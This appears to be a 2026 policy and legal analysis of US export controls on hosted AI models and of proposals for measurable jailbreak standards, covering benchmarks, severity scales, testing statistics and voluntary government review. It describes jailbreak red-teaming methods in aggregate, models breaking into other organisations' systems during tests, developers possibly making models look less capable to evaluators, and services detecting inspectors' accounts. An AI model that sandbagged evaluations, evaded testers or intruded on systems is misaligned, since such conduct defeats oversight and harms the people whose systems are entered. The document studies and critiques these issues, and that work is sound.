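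If BIS now read export law to cover the use of a hosted model, courts would probably give that reading little weight. Judges give more respect to interpretations that an agency has held consistently, and BIS publicly took the opposite position on cloud services for 17 years. *Loper Bright* also leaves agencies some freedom where Congress gives them discretion, as it did by telling the Commerce Department to set "appropriate" controls on emerging technologies. But that discretion applies more naturally to how strict a control should be than to what counts as an export.

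Judges usually, but not always, defer to national security officials on questions of risk. In Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called the government's record "slim", while the D.C. Circuit accepted the Pentagon's concerns under a different statute. Much would depend on the evidence the government had before Lutnick signed the letter.

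A developer could also ignore a letter and defend itself later, since ECRA requires a hearing before the department imposes a civil penalty. Few would take that risk, because the maximum penalty is $300,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. If each of a million foreign users counted as one violation, the theoretical total would be $300 billion. Wilful violations are also crimes, punishable by up to 20 years in prison.

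### Legion LegalTech's lawsuit

Anthropic did not challenge the order in court, but one of its customers did. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose, California, company that makes drafting and case-management tools for lawyers, sued on 23 June in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). It asked the court to set the order aside and said it would seek a preliminary injunction to block its enforcement in the meantime.

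Legion argued that the government had exceeded its powers under ECRA, IEEPA and the Administrative Procedure Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). The claim under the Administrative Procedure Act had an obvious problem, because ECRA is exempt from that act. Lutnick did not rely on IEEPA, but that statute is the source of the exemption for informational materials.

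To sue in federal court, a plaintiff must have standing, which means an injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. Legion had a good case for standing. It said it had a contractual right to use Fable 5 and had "lost the latest tool at the centre of its development instantaneously", as quoted in Bloomberg's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). The government could blame Anthropic for switching the model off for Americans too, but the order directly covered Legion's Canadian developers. Anthropic also restored Fable 5 within a day of the order ending, which suggests that a court could have restored access by setting the order aside.

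The case probably became moot when the order was lifted on 30 June, leaving the court nothing to decide. Legion could rely on two exceptions. A defendant usually cannot end a case by stopping the disputed conduct if it remains free to start again, and the department kept the option of restoring the licence requirement. Courts also sometimes decide disputes over actions that end before a case can finish, if the same plaintiff is likely to face the problem again. The order lasted only eighteen days, but Legion would have to show more than a theoretical chance of another one. The court does not appear to have ruled on Legion's claims.

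### A safety score as a licence condition

If a court or Congress confirmed that BIS had power over foreigners' use of hosted models, BIS could probably make a safety score a condition of a licence, as it already does with laboratory tests for some chip sales. It might, for example, let Anthropic serve foreign users only if no more than one in 1,000 test attacks extracted controlled information about weapons. But a test of whether a model gives bad medical advice would be hard to justify on grounds of national security or foreign policy.

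BIS could impose the condition on one company by letter, but a rule for every developer would need a public control. Mayer Brown suggests the 0Y521 series, which BIS created in 2012 as a temporary category for sensitive items not yet on the control list. The law firm Arent Fox, in *BIS Publishes Final Regulation Creating 0Y521 ECCNs for Emerging Technologies*, described the series as a way to control items first and deliberate later.

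To use the category, the Commerce Department needs the agreement of the Defense and State departments. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Supplement No. 5 to Part 774* requires them to find that the item gives the United States at least a significant military or intelligence advantage, or that foreign policy reasons justify a control. BIS then publishes a description of the item in the Federal Register. A listing normally lasts a year while the government seeks a longer-term control, often with other countries. In January 2020, BIS used the category for AI software that trains a neural network to find objects in geospatial images, and it later extended the listing to January 2023.

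For hosted models, BIS could define the controlled item by its capabilities and publish the test score it expected licence applicants to reach. But the only licence exception for items in the holding category is for certain government uses. Every developer whose model exceeded the capability threshold would therefore need its own licence before serving foreigners, even if the model easily passed the test.

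An ordinary listed control would be more convenient. BIS could create a licence exception for any hosted model that reached the score, so its developer would not have to apply for a licence. ExecutiveGov's *Commerce Department Implements Export Controls on Critical Tech to Protect National Security* reports that BIS has used an interim final rule to put worldwide controls on quantum computing items and advanced chipmaking equipment. ECRA would not generally require BIS to invite comments first, but BIS would have to notify two congressional committees before changing the EAR.

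BIS would also have to decide which models needed the test. In *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, Hoefer (2026) contrasts controlling any model with a dangerous capability with controlling only those that add to what an adversary can already do. The first approach is easier to administer and may catch a danger before it spreads, but the second fits ECRA better because Congress recognised in the Act that American controls work less well on items widely available abroad. In Anthropic's tests, the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws as Fable 5, so a licence rule based on those flaws would have kept very little from foreign attackers.

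President Trump ruled out mandatory licensing of frontier models in his executive order of 2 June 2026, but he could change that policy without Congress. The legal difficulty is that a minimum score required for foreign users would in practice apply to everyone, since most developers cannot reliably tell which users are foreign. A developer could then argue that BIS was using export law to regulate a domestic product, and that Congress would have said so clearly if it had meant to allow this.

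## Summer 2026: attempts to define a measurable jailbreak standard

No existing test could serve on its own as the legal minimum for a hosted model's resistance to jailbreaks. The closest candidate is the Minimal Standard for Safeguards, which the research organisation FAR.AI released in July 2026. It identifies models with weak safeguards, and two of the four flagship models in its first round did badly. But a model can do well on it and still be jailbroken by a skilled attacker. Other proposals from that summer rate the severity of individual jailbreaks, which would help officials respond to a jailbreak but not decide which models to allow.

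### Asking the same questions with and without an attack

MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops standard tests for AI, built its jailbreak test on an earlier one called AILuminate. AILuminate tests a model with questions from 12 hazard categories, including violent crime, weapons of mass destruction, privacy and self-harm, and counts the unsafe answers. The model then gets one of five grades, from Poor to Excellent.

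Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025) explain in *AILuminate Security* that only the top grade has a fixed limit, allowing unsafe answers to no more than 0.1% of questions. The other grades compare the model with a reference model. A model graded "Good", for example, gives between 0.5 and 1.5 times as many unsafe answers as the reference model. This would be awkward in a statute, because the required level of safety would change whenever MLCommons chose a new reference model.

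The draft Jailbreak Benchmark, version 0.5, uses 1,200 of the AILuminate questions. Testers ask each question plainly, then again with each of a set of known attacks. The "resilience gap" is the percentage of safe answers without an attack minus the percentage under attack.

Suppose one model answers 95% of the plain questions safely and 80% of them under attack, a gap of 15 points. Another answers 60% safely and 55% under attack, a gap of 5 points. Under attack, the second model gives more than twice as many unsafe answers as the first, but a law that capped the gap would favour it. A legal minimum should therefore apply to the result under attack.

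Goel and colleagues tested 39 open-weight text models, which they did not name. Under attack, the average share of safe answers fell from 79.9% to 60.1%. For questions about weapons of mass destruction, it fell to 56.4%. Attacks lowered the grade of 35 models, and no model scored better than Good under attack. These results are weak evidence about hosted models, which usually have classifiers as well as trained refusals.

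The grading was also too inaccurate for a legal limit. An AI model judged the answers. In a check against known cases, it marked 17.1% of unsafe answers as safe and 29.7% of safe answers as unsafe. If those error rates held throughout, a model that never gave an unsafe answer would still have about 30% of its answers marked unsafe, and a measured rate of 40% would mean a true rate of about 19%. Errors of this size matter less when the aim is to compare models using the same grader. Goel and colleagues accept that the grader is not good enough for a finished benchmark, and say that their grades do not measure risk because an attacker needs to succeed only once.

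The benchmark was due in early 2026. In February, MLCommons (2026) instead published a system for classifying attacks by how they work, and stressed that this was not a benchmark. It argued that testers who use informal collections of attacks have trouble justifying their coverage to auditors and regulators. The 2025 results show why the choice of attacks matters. A few techniques caused much of the damage and one had almost no effect, but the score counted them all equally. Adding weak attacks would therefore improve every model's score.

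### Rating the jailbreak instead of the model

The dispute over Fable 5 was partly about how serious one jailbreak was. On 26 June, while the model was still offline, CNAS proposed judging jailbreaks on four axes. Anthropic followed within days with a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) reported on 3 July. Amazon, Microsoft and Google were among the companies working on the scale with Anthropic, according to Quartz. The two proposals cover similar questions.

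| Question about the jailbreak | Anthropic's criterion | CNAS's axis |
|---|---|---|
| How dangerous is the help it unlocks? | Capability gain | Unlocks |
| How many kinds of request does it work on? | Breadth | Universality |
| How easily can others obtain it? | Discoverability | Diffusion |
| How much effort does it take to turn it into an attack? | Ease of weaponization | Partly covered by diffusion |
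| Does it work in long tasks as well as single exchanges? | No separate criterion | Depth |

Anthropic adds up the scores on its four criteria to get a level from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors can raise the level if they think the formula understates the danger, for instance because a fix is unlikely soon, but they can't lower it. A jailbreak that gives attackers nothing beyond their existing tools is rated CJS-0 whatever its other scores.

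Anthropic illustrates that rule with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find the flaw at that time would have given attackers something new, but the same jailbreak would not help them now because every security scanner detects Log4Shell. The rating therefore depends on what other tools can do, as well as on the model.

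By this reasoning, the jailbreak that led to Fable 5 going offline would rate at or near the bottom, since Anthropic says several other models could find the same vulnerabilities. The company has an obvious interest in a scale that rates the jailbreak so low. Assessors could raise the rating if they thought the technique might unlock more on a harder target, but the draft does not specify who the assessors should be.

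Under CNAS's proposal, two government bodies, CAISI and the NSA, would receive jailbreak reports, reproduce each jailbreak, test it on other companies' models and assess the risk. Officials would then choose a response proportionate to the risk, ranging from a fix, to limiting access to users with verified identities, to a complete shutdown.

By November, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, had proposed its own rating for jailbreaks. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, compares it to CVSS, the system that security teams use to score software flaws. *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, from the newsletter Resilient Cyber, draws lessons from CVSS and EPSS, a later system that estimates how likely attackers are to exploit a flaw. Security teams use both because attackers never exploit many of the flaws that look severe, and the same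 may prove true of jailbreaks.

None of these scales provides a pass mark for a model. They rate individual jailbreaks, so they cannot rate a model with none reported. Such a model may be secure, or perhaps nobody has tried hard to break it. A law could require companies to fix any known jailbreak rated CJS-3 or above, but a regulator would have to try to jailbreak a model to judge it before its release.

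### How the FAR.AI standard works

Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, describe such a test. They collected 67 known jailbreak techniques, mostly adapted from public sources, which attackers can combine in more than 100 million ways. They tried 1,000 random combinations and 500 that an experienced tester chose.

The test has 360 harmful goals, 72 in each of five fields: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half of the goals are technical requests that would be dangerous whatever the user's stated purpose. The other half are simpler and make the harmful purpose plain. Each combination starts with eight goals per field. If it works on at least half of them, it moves on to 24 more, and if it works on half of those, to all 72.

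A combination counts as a universal jailbreak if it succeeds on at least 75% (54 of 72) of the goals in one field. An answer counts as a success only if an AI grader finds that it complies with the request, stays on the subject and contains enough of the harmful information on a checklist.

The standard requires "reasonable, state-of-the-art safeguards", so that no known or easily discovered version of these jailbreaks reliably gets practical help. That wording is open to interpretation, but Timm and colleagues treat even one universal jailbreak as a sign that a model needs better safeguards. Results differed widely among the four flagship models in the week of 13 July and an earlier round that included Gemini.

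| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert combinations | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |

These differences are too large to be due to chance. Two companies already had safeguards that withstood every attack in the test, so the standard is achievable. A regulator who adopted it could cite this result to answer the objection that it is impossible to meet, a common objection to the guardrails officials reportedly wanted in June.

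The cost figures are less suitable for a law. FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), says an attacker could break Grok in its weakest field for $24, while a more elaborate estimate in the full report gives at least $102 for every field. Both estimates rank the models in the same order, but a statute requiring a minimum cost would have to specify the formula. The estimates also assume that the attacker has FAR.AI's tools.

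### What a pass leaves out

Timm and colleagues say that a model that fails their standard lacks state-of-the-art security, but that one that passes may still be insecure. The test omits many kinds of harm and many jailbreaks, including attacks that adapt to the model's replies. These attacks cost more but work better against strong safeguards.

According to CNAS, Britain's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours in April 2026. FAR.AI tested the same model around the end of June and found none. OpenAI may have fixed the weakness in between, and the two teams may have defined "universal" differently. Still, resisting a fixed list of techniques does not show that a model would withstand a skilled team.

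The 75% rule also does not count isolated failures. When FAR.AI asked each of its questions ten times without a jailbreak, GPT-5.6 Sol gave at least one harmful answer to one of the cyber questions, and Grok 4.5 did so for 15 of the 360 questions. A technique that worked on 53 of the 72 questions in a field would not count as universal, though an attacker might need only one of those answers. The threshold is reasonable for finding generally weak safeguards but too lenient for the most dangerous requests.

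A pass also applies only to the service tested. FAR.AI used each developer's own interface, so its result for Fable 5 may not hold for a copy that Amazon runs with different monitoring. A developer can change its classifiers soon after a test. A law would therefore need to cover each way of selling the model and require new tests after important changes.

### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose a regulator wants to know whether fewer than 1% of attacks succeed against a model. If each attack independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that *n* attacks all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If all *n* fail, the regulator can reject any value of *p* for which that chance is below 5%. This gives a 95% upper bound of about 3/*n*, known as the rule of three. After 300 attacks without a success, the regulator can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1%.

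A low success rate for one attempt can still mean a high chance of success for someone who keeps trying. With a 1% success rate, the chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

| Success rate per attempt | Clean trials needed to show a lower rate | Chance of a success in 100 attempts | Chance of a success in 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | About 300 | 63% | Over 99.9% |
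| 0.1% | About 3,000 | 10% | 63% |
| 0.01% | About 30,000 | 1% | 10% |

The company Gray Swan publishes the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which lists the success rate per jailbreak attempt for recent models. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, has a rate of 1.4% for chemical weapons and 2.9% for biological weapons. The rates for Google's Gemini 4 Neon are 5.7% and 6.2%. Both models would exceed a 1% limit on this test. If the attempts were independent, an attacker who made 100 of them would have a 76% chance of getting a chemical weapons answer from Astra and would almost certainly get one from Gemini.

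A test with 300 trials and no permitted failures would also often fail models that meet the limit. A model with a true jailbreak success rate of 0.5%, half the limit, would pass only 22% of the time. Even at 0.1%, it would fail about a quarter of the time. The regulator could allow one failure, but would then need about 475 trials for the same confidence. Repeated tests would make it easier to pass by luck. A model exactly at the 1% limit has a 5% chance of passing a single test, but a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten. A law would have to limit retests or count all the results together.

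FAR.AI tested 1,000 random combinations on Fable 5 and found no universal jailbreak. By the rule of three, the share of all combinations that the test would count as universal is probably below 0.3%. But 0.3% of 100 million combinations is 300,000, so the result is consistent with there being no such combinations or hundreds of thousands.

### Why attacks are not independent

All of this assumes that the result of each attempt is independent of the others. If 300 test attacks consist of 30 techniques in ten slightly different wordings each, and a model that blocks one wording always blocks the other nine, the regulator has only 30 independent results, and the upper bound rises from 1% to 10%. MLCommons' classification of attacks could help testers avoid counting the same technique more than once.

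Attackers can also learn from which requests the model refuses and change the next one, so the hundredth attempt may be much more likely to succeed than the first. Once an attack works, the attacker can reuse or share it. Skill also makes a large difference. In FAR.AI's results, 6.3% of the random combinations were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, compared with 77% of those chosen by the experienced tester.

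The developer of a hosted model can also notice hundreds of similar prompts, close the account and retrain its classifier, so an attacker may never get 100 attempts. A test that sends single questions doesn't measure this protection. The actual risk could therefore be higher or lower than the result of a simple calculation, and a score is better understood as a result under stated conditions than as the probability of a real attack.

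### The cost of false alarms

A model that refused every request would pass FAR.AI's test, which contains no harmless questions. Developers have to balance resistance to jailbreaks against the number of legitimate users they turn away. Out of every million harmless requests, classifiers would block 1,000 at a rate of 0.1%, 10,000 at 1%, and 50,000 at 5%, which is the limit on refusals in China's test.

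Harmful requests are rare, so most blocked requests may be harmless even if the classifiers are accurate. Suppose a service receives a million harmless requests and 100 harmful ones. Classifiers that catch 99% of the harmful requests and wrongly block 1% of the harmless ones would block 99 harmful requests and 10,000 harmless ones, so only about one blocked request in 100 would be harmful. A programmer whose coding assistant sends 50 harmless requests a day would have about a 40% chance of being interrupted at least once that day, and security researchers would probably be interrupted more often.

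Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that combines the share of harmful requests a model refuses with the share of harmless requests it answers, with more weight on the first. The index is useful for comparing products, but because it is an average, a good result on one measure can partly offset a bad result on the other. A law would do better to set a separate limit for each, as the Chinese standard does.

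### Arguments about making a score law

The main legal advantage of a score is that companies know what they have to achieve. A published test with a pass mark would avoid the vagueness that led a court to throw out the FTC's order against LabMD. It would also let Anthropic ask whether OpenAI's models had faced the same test, a question the June order left unanswered.

Critics reply that developers would train their models to pass the test. F5's *Adversarial Poetry and the Efficacy of AI Guardrails*, from a company that sells AI security products, recommends testing on data the developer has not seen. Gray Swan keeps its questions private for this reason, and MLCommons plans a hidden set for its finished benchmark. A regulator could also follow FAR.AI's approach by publishing the list of techniques and drawing new combinations for each test. Training a model to resist all of them would be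 an improvement, even if it did nothing about other attacks. A hosted service could also recognise an inspector's account and filter it more strictly, much as Volkswagen's software detected emissions tests. Inspectors should therefore buy access anonymously.

A fixed test also goes out of date. In June, NIST, the federal standards agency that houses CAISI, announced a mathematical proof that it said supports continuous monitoring and updating of AI systems (NIST 2026). FAR.AI promises to revise its standard as attacks and defences change. A legislature could keep the legal duty the same and give an agency the power to update the test. Developers would then be less certain about next year's requirement, but an obsolete test would falsely reassure the public.

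Grading errors are harder to deal with. In a check of 600 answers, FAR.AI's automated grader wrongly flagged 2.3% of harmless answers and missed 23.6% of successful jailbreaks. With a 1% limit, false flags alone could make a perfectly safe model fail. People could correct this by reviewing the flagged answers, which would number only about seven in 300. The missed jailbreaks are a bigger problem because nobody knows which answers to review. If the grader misses 23.6% of successes, the regulator needs about 390 clean trials instead of 300.

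The effect on FAR.AI's 75% rule could be larger. In biology, the grader missed a third of the successful jailbreaks. If it missed them evenly, a technique that worked on all 72 biology goals would score about 48, short of the 54 needed to count as universal. The misses can't be quite that even, because the test found ten universal biology jailbreaks for the older Grok 4.3. Still, the grader's misses make finding none for Grok 4.5 weaker evidence of safety.

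Experts may also disagree about which answers are harmful. The specialists who reviewed FAR.AI's technical goals differed most over chemistry and explosives, where dangerous knowledge often has ordinary uses. In cybersecurity, Anthropic intends to block searches for security flaws that other widely available models can't find, but allow searches for simpler ones. The range of blocked searches therefore changes whenever a competitor releases a better model. A regulator would need a way to settle such cases before a company failed to meet the standard because of them.

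Perhaps the most important objection is that a jailbreak score doesn't measure how dangerous the model is. A weak model that answers every harmful request may do less harm than a very capable one whose safeguards fail once in 10,000 attempts. FAR.AI checks whether an answer is specific and relevant, but not whether it is correct or would help someone build a weapon. FAR.AI replies that its test is only a minimum. That justifies requiring the basic safeguards of every powerful model, but not treating all models that pass as equally safe.

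Secret test questions can be unfair to developers, who can't easily challenge a test they haven't seen. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the White House did not publicly release the voluntary testing framework it completed in August. Some secrecy is necessary, since a public list of successful jailbreaks would help attackers. FAR.AI compromised by publishing its methods and results and showing developers the unredacted report before release. A regulator could do the same, and could also give the exact prompts and answers to any developer that failed and let an independent laboratory repeat the test.

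### Alternatives to a single score

One alternative is to set a deadline for fixing jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, write that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, but that researchers have no safe and reliable way to report one. Gleave runs FAR.AI, whose researchers find and report jailbreaks. In ordinary software security, researchers typically give a company 30, 60 or 90 days before they publish a flaw. A law could set shorter deadlines for more severe jailbreaks, such as one day for a critical one.

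Deadlines for fixing jailbreaks suit hosted models because a fix reaches every user at once. But a deadline does nothing about jailbreaks that attackers keep to themselves, and it gives developers little reason to look for weaknesses before release. Companies would also have strong reason to argue for a lower severity rating, so someone else would have to set the final rating.

A standard could also combine a low minimum score with expert testing. An automated test like FAR.AI's would screen out models with poor safeguards, and specialists would then attack the most capable of the remaining models for a fixed time. The result would depend on who does the testing, however. CNAS reports that one version of Anthropic's defences withstood more than 1,700 hours of attacks without a universal jailbreak, while Britain's AI Security Institute took six hours to find one for GPT-5.5. Because both the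 models and the testers differed, the figures do not show how much of the gap was due to the safeguards. A fair rule would specify the testers' qualifications, access and time, and might use two teams when a decision is close.

This combination of automated and expert testing would probably be the most useful for a regulator today. The automated part is practical to repeat after every update and tests competitors under the same conditions. The expert part covers adaptive attacks, which the automated part omits. A legislature could make the automated part a firm requirement and use the expert part to decide what further safeguards a particular model needs, although that decision would again involve some discretion.

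The required score could also rise with the model's capabilities. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that federal agencies set hazard levels for AI and require safeguards at each level, as they already do for nuclear facilities and laboratories that handle dangerous germs. A model that could help only with textbook chemistry might need to pass a basic test, while one that could guide a novice through making a nerve agent might need 30,000 clean trials and months of expert attacks.

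This addresses the objection that a score doesn't account for danger, but it also requires measuring what the model can do without its safeguards. Outside testers can measure that only if the developer gives them an unprotected version. A developer close to the next level would also have a reason to make its model look less capable during the test. Agencies would also have to decide what to do with a level once anyone could download a model with the same abilities. Strict safeguards on a hosted model would then stop fewer attackers but still inconvenience its users.

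## June to December 2026: voluntary testing, company commitments and a licence rule for data centres

From June to December 2026, the Trump administration relied mainly on companies' cooperation to check AI models before release. An executive order of 2 June invited developers to show the government their most capable models early, and six companies signed a safety accord with the President in September. Neither document carries legal penalties or sets a published safety level. An export rule that took effect on 19 November is binding, but it restricts who may use advanced chips in foreign data centres and does not cover how models behave.

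### The order of 2 June

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 ten days before the Commerce Department acted against Anthropic. Officials had argued for weeks over how restrictive and mandatory the order's testing programme should be, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of AI models' cyber capabilities. They also had to choose a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models exceed it, after consulting other officials.

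The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework for developers. A developer can ask whether a model it is still working on is covered. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. Early access is meant to help partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure, strengthen their defences. The 30 days come before the release to partners, so the public may have to wait longer.

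The threshold concerns what a model can do in a cyberattack, not how well its safeguards work, so a covered model might have excellent classifiers or none. The order does not specify what test result would make a model fit for release. According to NIST (2026), CAISI was already testing models under separate agreements with developers, who often supplied versions with reduced or removed safeguards. Testing such a version shows what an attacker could do after a successful jailbreak, but testers need the normal version to find out how hard it is to jailbreak. In June, officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on these reviews, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

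Under section 3(c), nothing in the order's provisions on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have created such a requirement without a statute, and the order does not invoke any.

Section 3(c) limits only section 3 of the order, and section 5 leaves agencies' existing legal powers unchanged. The Commerce Department could therefore demand an export licence for Fable 5 without contradicting the order's wording, whether or not export law allowed the demand. A developer cannot sue to enforce section 3(c), because the order creates no rights against the government.

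A developer that does not take part faces no penalty under the order. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues warned clients of the law firm Skadden that such a developer may still be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts or becoming a trusted partner. Another firm, Ropes & Gray, expected wide participation to turn the framework into a standard of care. If that happened, a person harmed by a jailbroken model might argue in court that the developer was careless to skip the review.

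### A framework that few people have read

On 3 August, the White House announced that it had completed the framework on time but would not reveal its contents, according to *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (Axios, 2026). Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had commented on a draft. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that officials went through the framework the next day with a selected group that included Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. The companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026).

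Most of what outsiders know about the framework comes from anonymous people who attended the meetings or heard about them. A covered model must be closed, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose a national security risk, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Nolan's source said officials had not clearly defined the last two conditions. Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review together, so no single agency is in charge.

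Companies are supposed to submit models that are nearly ready for launch. Testing at this stage makes sense for safeguards, which may change late in development, but a developer with a launch date has a strong reason to resist changes that need much retraining. During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment with detailed access logs and limits on which employees may use it. Nolan thinks these limits may apply to the developer's own staff. If so, the framework would restrict a company's internal use of an unreleased model. The EU's AI Act may not cover such use at all.

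The framework leaves out open models, though officials were considering adding them, according to The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026). Early review would arguably be more valuable for an open model, since its developer cannot withdraw it after release. But Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot are unlikely to hand their unreleased models to the NSA.

In September, people close to the process told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that they still did not know how a company should approach the government, who would review its model or which models were covered. One of them summed up the official definition of a frontier model as "you know what I mean". Semafor reported that companies that missed the August briefing may stay out because they know too little about the framework. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026).

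Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a policy group, told The Daily Signal that there may be good reasons to classify the tests but none to hide how the programme works. He seems to be right. The test questions could help an attacker, but knowing who makes the decision, how long it takes and whether a developer can object probably would not.

### GPT-5.6 and the claim of hidden licensing

While officials were still drafting the framework, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, GPT-5.6, to partners the government had approved. Axios described this as the first time the government had asked an American developer to restrict a model before its launch. A source said the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability.

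OpenAI began the limited release on 26 June. It planned to give 20 partners access, including through Amazon Bedrock, according to Quartz (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that the government was approving access "customer by customer". Such approval is practical only for a hosted model, because a customer who had downloaded the weights could pass them on.

CAISI ran further tests, and OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. The company released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light". A White House official rejected that description and said, "No such permission is required or granted."

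Google also cooperated, saying on 21 July that it had given the government early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model, according to Forlini. *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale, 2026) reported on 24 June that the White House had been publicly pressing Meta to submit models for review.

Critics from different political camps concluded that the voluntary system was really a licensing system. On the day of OpenAI's preview, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) complained that "nobody knows what the requirements are to get licensed", including the administration. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the government's steps together amount to a licence, though no single step created one, and that the order against Anthropic implicitly threatens every developer. It also warns that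 a president could choose political allies as trusted partners and exclude opponents, but accepts that the action against Anthropic's models may have been legitimate.

The events of June support the critics. Anthropic did not agree to withdraw Fable 5 when officials asked, and it lost two models the same day. Two weeks later, OpenAI accepted a restriction that Altman publicly called "bad news". After seeing what happened to Anthropic, any developer would have thought carefully before refusing.

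Some evidence points the other way. OpenAI had been working with officials on GPT-5.6 since before the order to Anthropic, so fear of a similar order cannot explain all its cooperation. Fortune (2026) reported that the company called its participation voluntary. The critics also do not identify a developer that was punished for refusing a review before release. Fable 5 was already on sale when the government intervened.

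The review of GPT-5.6 probably worked as an approval. OpenAI waited until officials were satisfied, and it had good reason to fear the consequences of launching sooner. Legally, it could still launch the model unless the Commerce Department ordered otherwise. A licensing statute would normally specify what a company had to show and let it challenge a refusal. OpenAI had neither protection, and other developers did not learn what test result, if any, had been good enough. It is less clear whether later reviews worked the same way, because the framework is secret and most of the public evidence concerns this one model.

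### The September accord

On 29 September, President Trump signed an accord at the White House with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) does not list Amazon or Microsoft, which host other companies' models, among the signatories.

The accord has four voluntary commitments. Each company will introduce "robust internal controls", hire an independent outside auditor to assess whether those controls work, and set up a board committee to evaluate the auditor's reports. The fourth commitment is presumably an internal team to monitor safety, which is listed in the later timetable. The companies also agreed to protections against unintended access to computer systems, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety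 pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Several of the companies had recently disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", which is a fair description of a promise that has no legal penalty. The text leaves open the possibility of turning the commitments into law later. Trump then created a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The accord had no dates, but on 3 December the White House published deadlines that the task force had agreed with the companies. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

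| Deadline | What each company should have by then |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | An in-house safety monitoring team, an outside auditor, and a public plan with dates for introducing technical safeguards |
| 31 January 2027 | Its own minimum standards for those safeguards and, as a target only, a compliance review by independent board members |

The timetable sets no deadline for the auditors to finish their work. The standards due in January are internal, so each company apparently writes its own. As with Illinois's audits, an auditor could catch a company that broke its own standards, but not necessarily one that set them too low.

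A company that misses a deadline faces no legal penalty for that alone, because the pledges are voluntary. Officials could criticise it publicly or become less willing to buy its products, but they could restrict its models only under another power, such as export law. But Anthropic made separate promises in June, and the Commerce Department may bring back its licence requirement if the company breaks them.

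### Enforcing a broken promise under other laws

The government would probably lose if it sued for breach of contract. A contract requires an intention to create legal obligations, and an accord that both sides describe as voluntary is poor evidence of that intention.

Consumer-protection law is more promising. The FTC has long treated broken public promises as deceptive. In 2011, it accused Facebook of breaking its promises about users' privacy. Facebook settled without paying a fine but agreed to a binding order, and in 2019 it paid $5 billion for violating that order. The FTC could do the same with an AI developer, although a first case would usually produce only an order about future conduct.

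The FTC would have to show that the promise mattered to customers. Few people choose a chatbot because its developer hired an auditor by 31 December, so a case over missing that date by two weeks would be weak. The case would be much stronger if a company told customers that an independent auditor had approved its safeguards when no auditor had. State attorneys general could bring similar claims without waiting for the FTC. California's suit accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about the security of its test environments, and a ruling could show how precise such a promise has to be.

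California's SB 53 offers a more direct way to enforce company promises, because the state can fine large developers that break their own safety frameworks. If a company copied its promises under the accord into its framework, the state could enforce them, so companies have a reason to leave them out.

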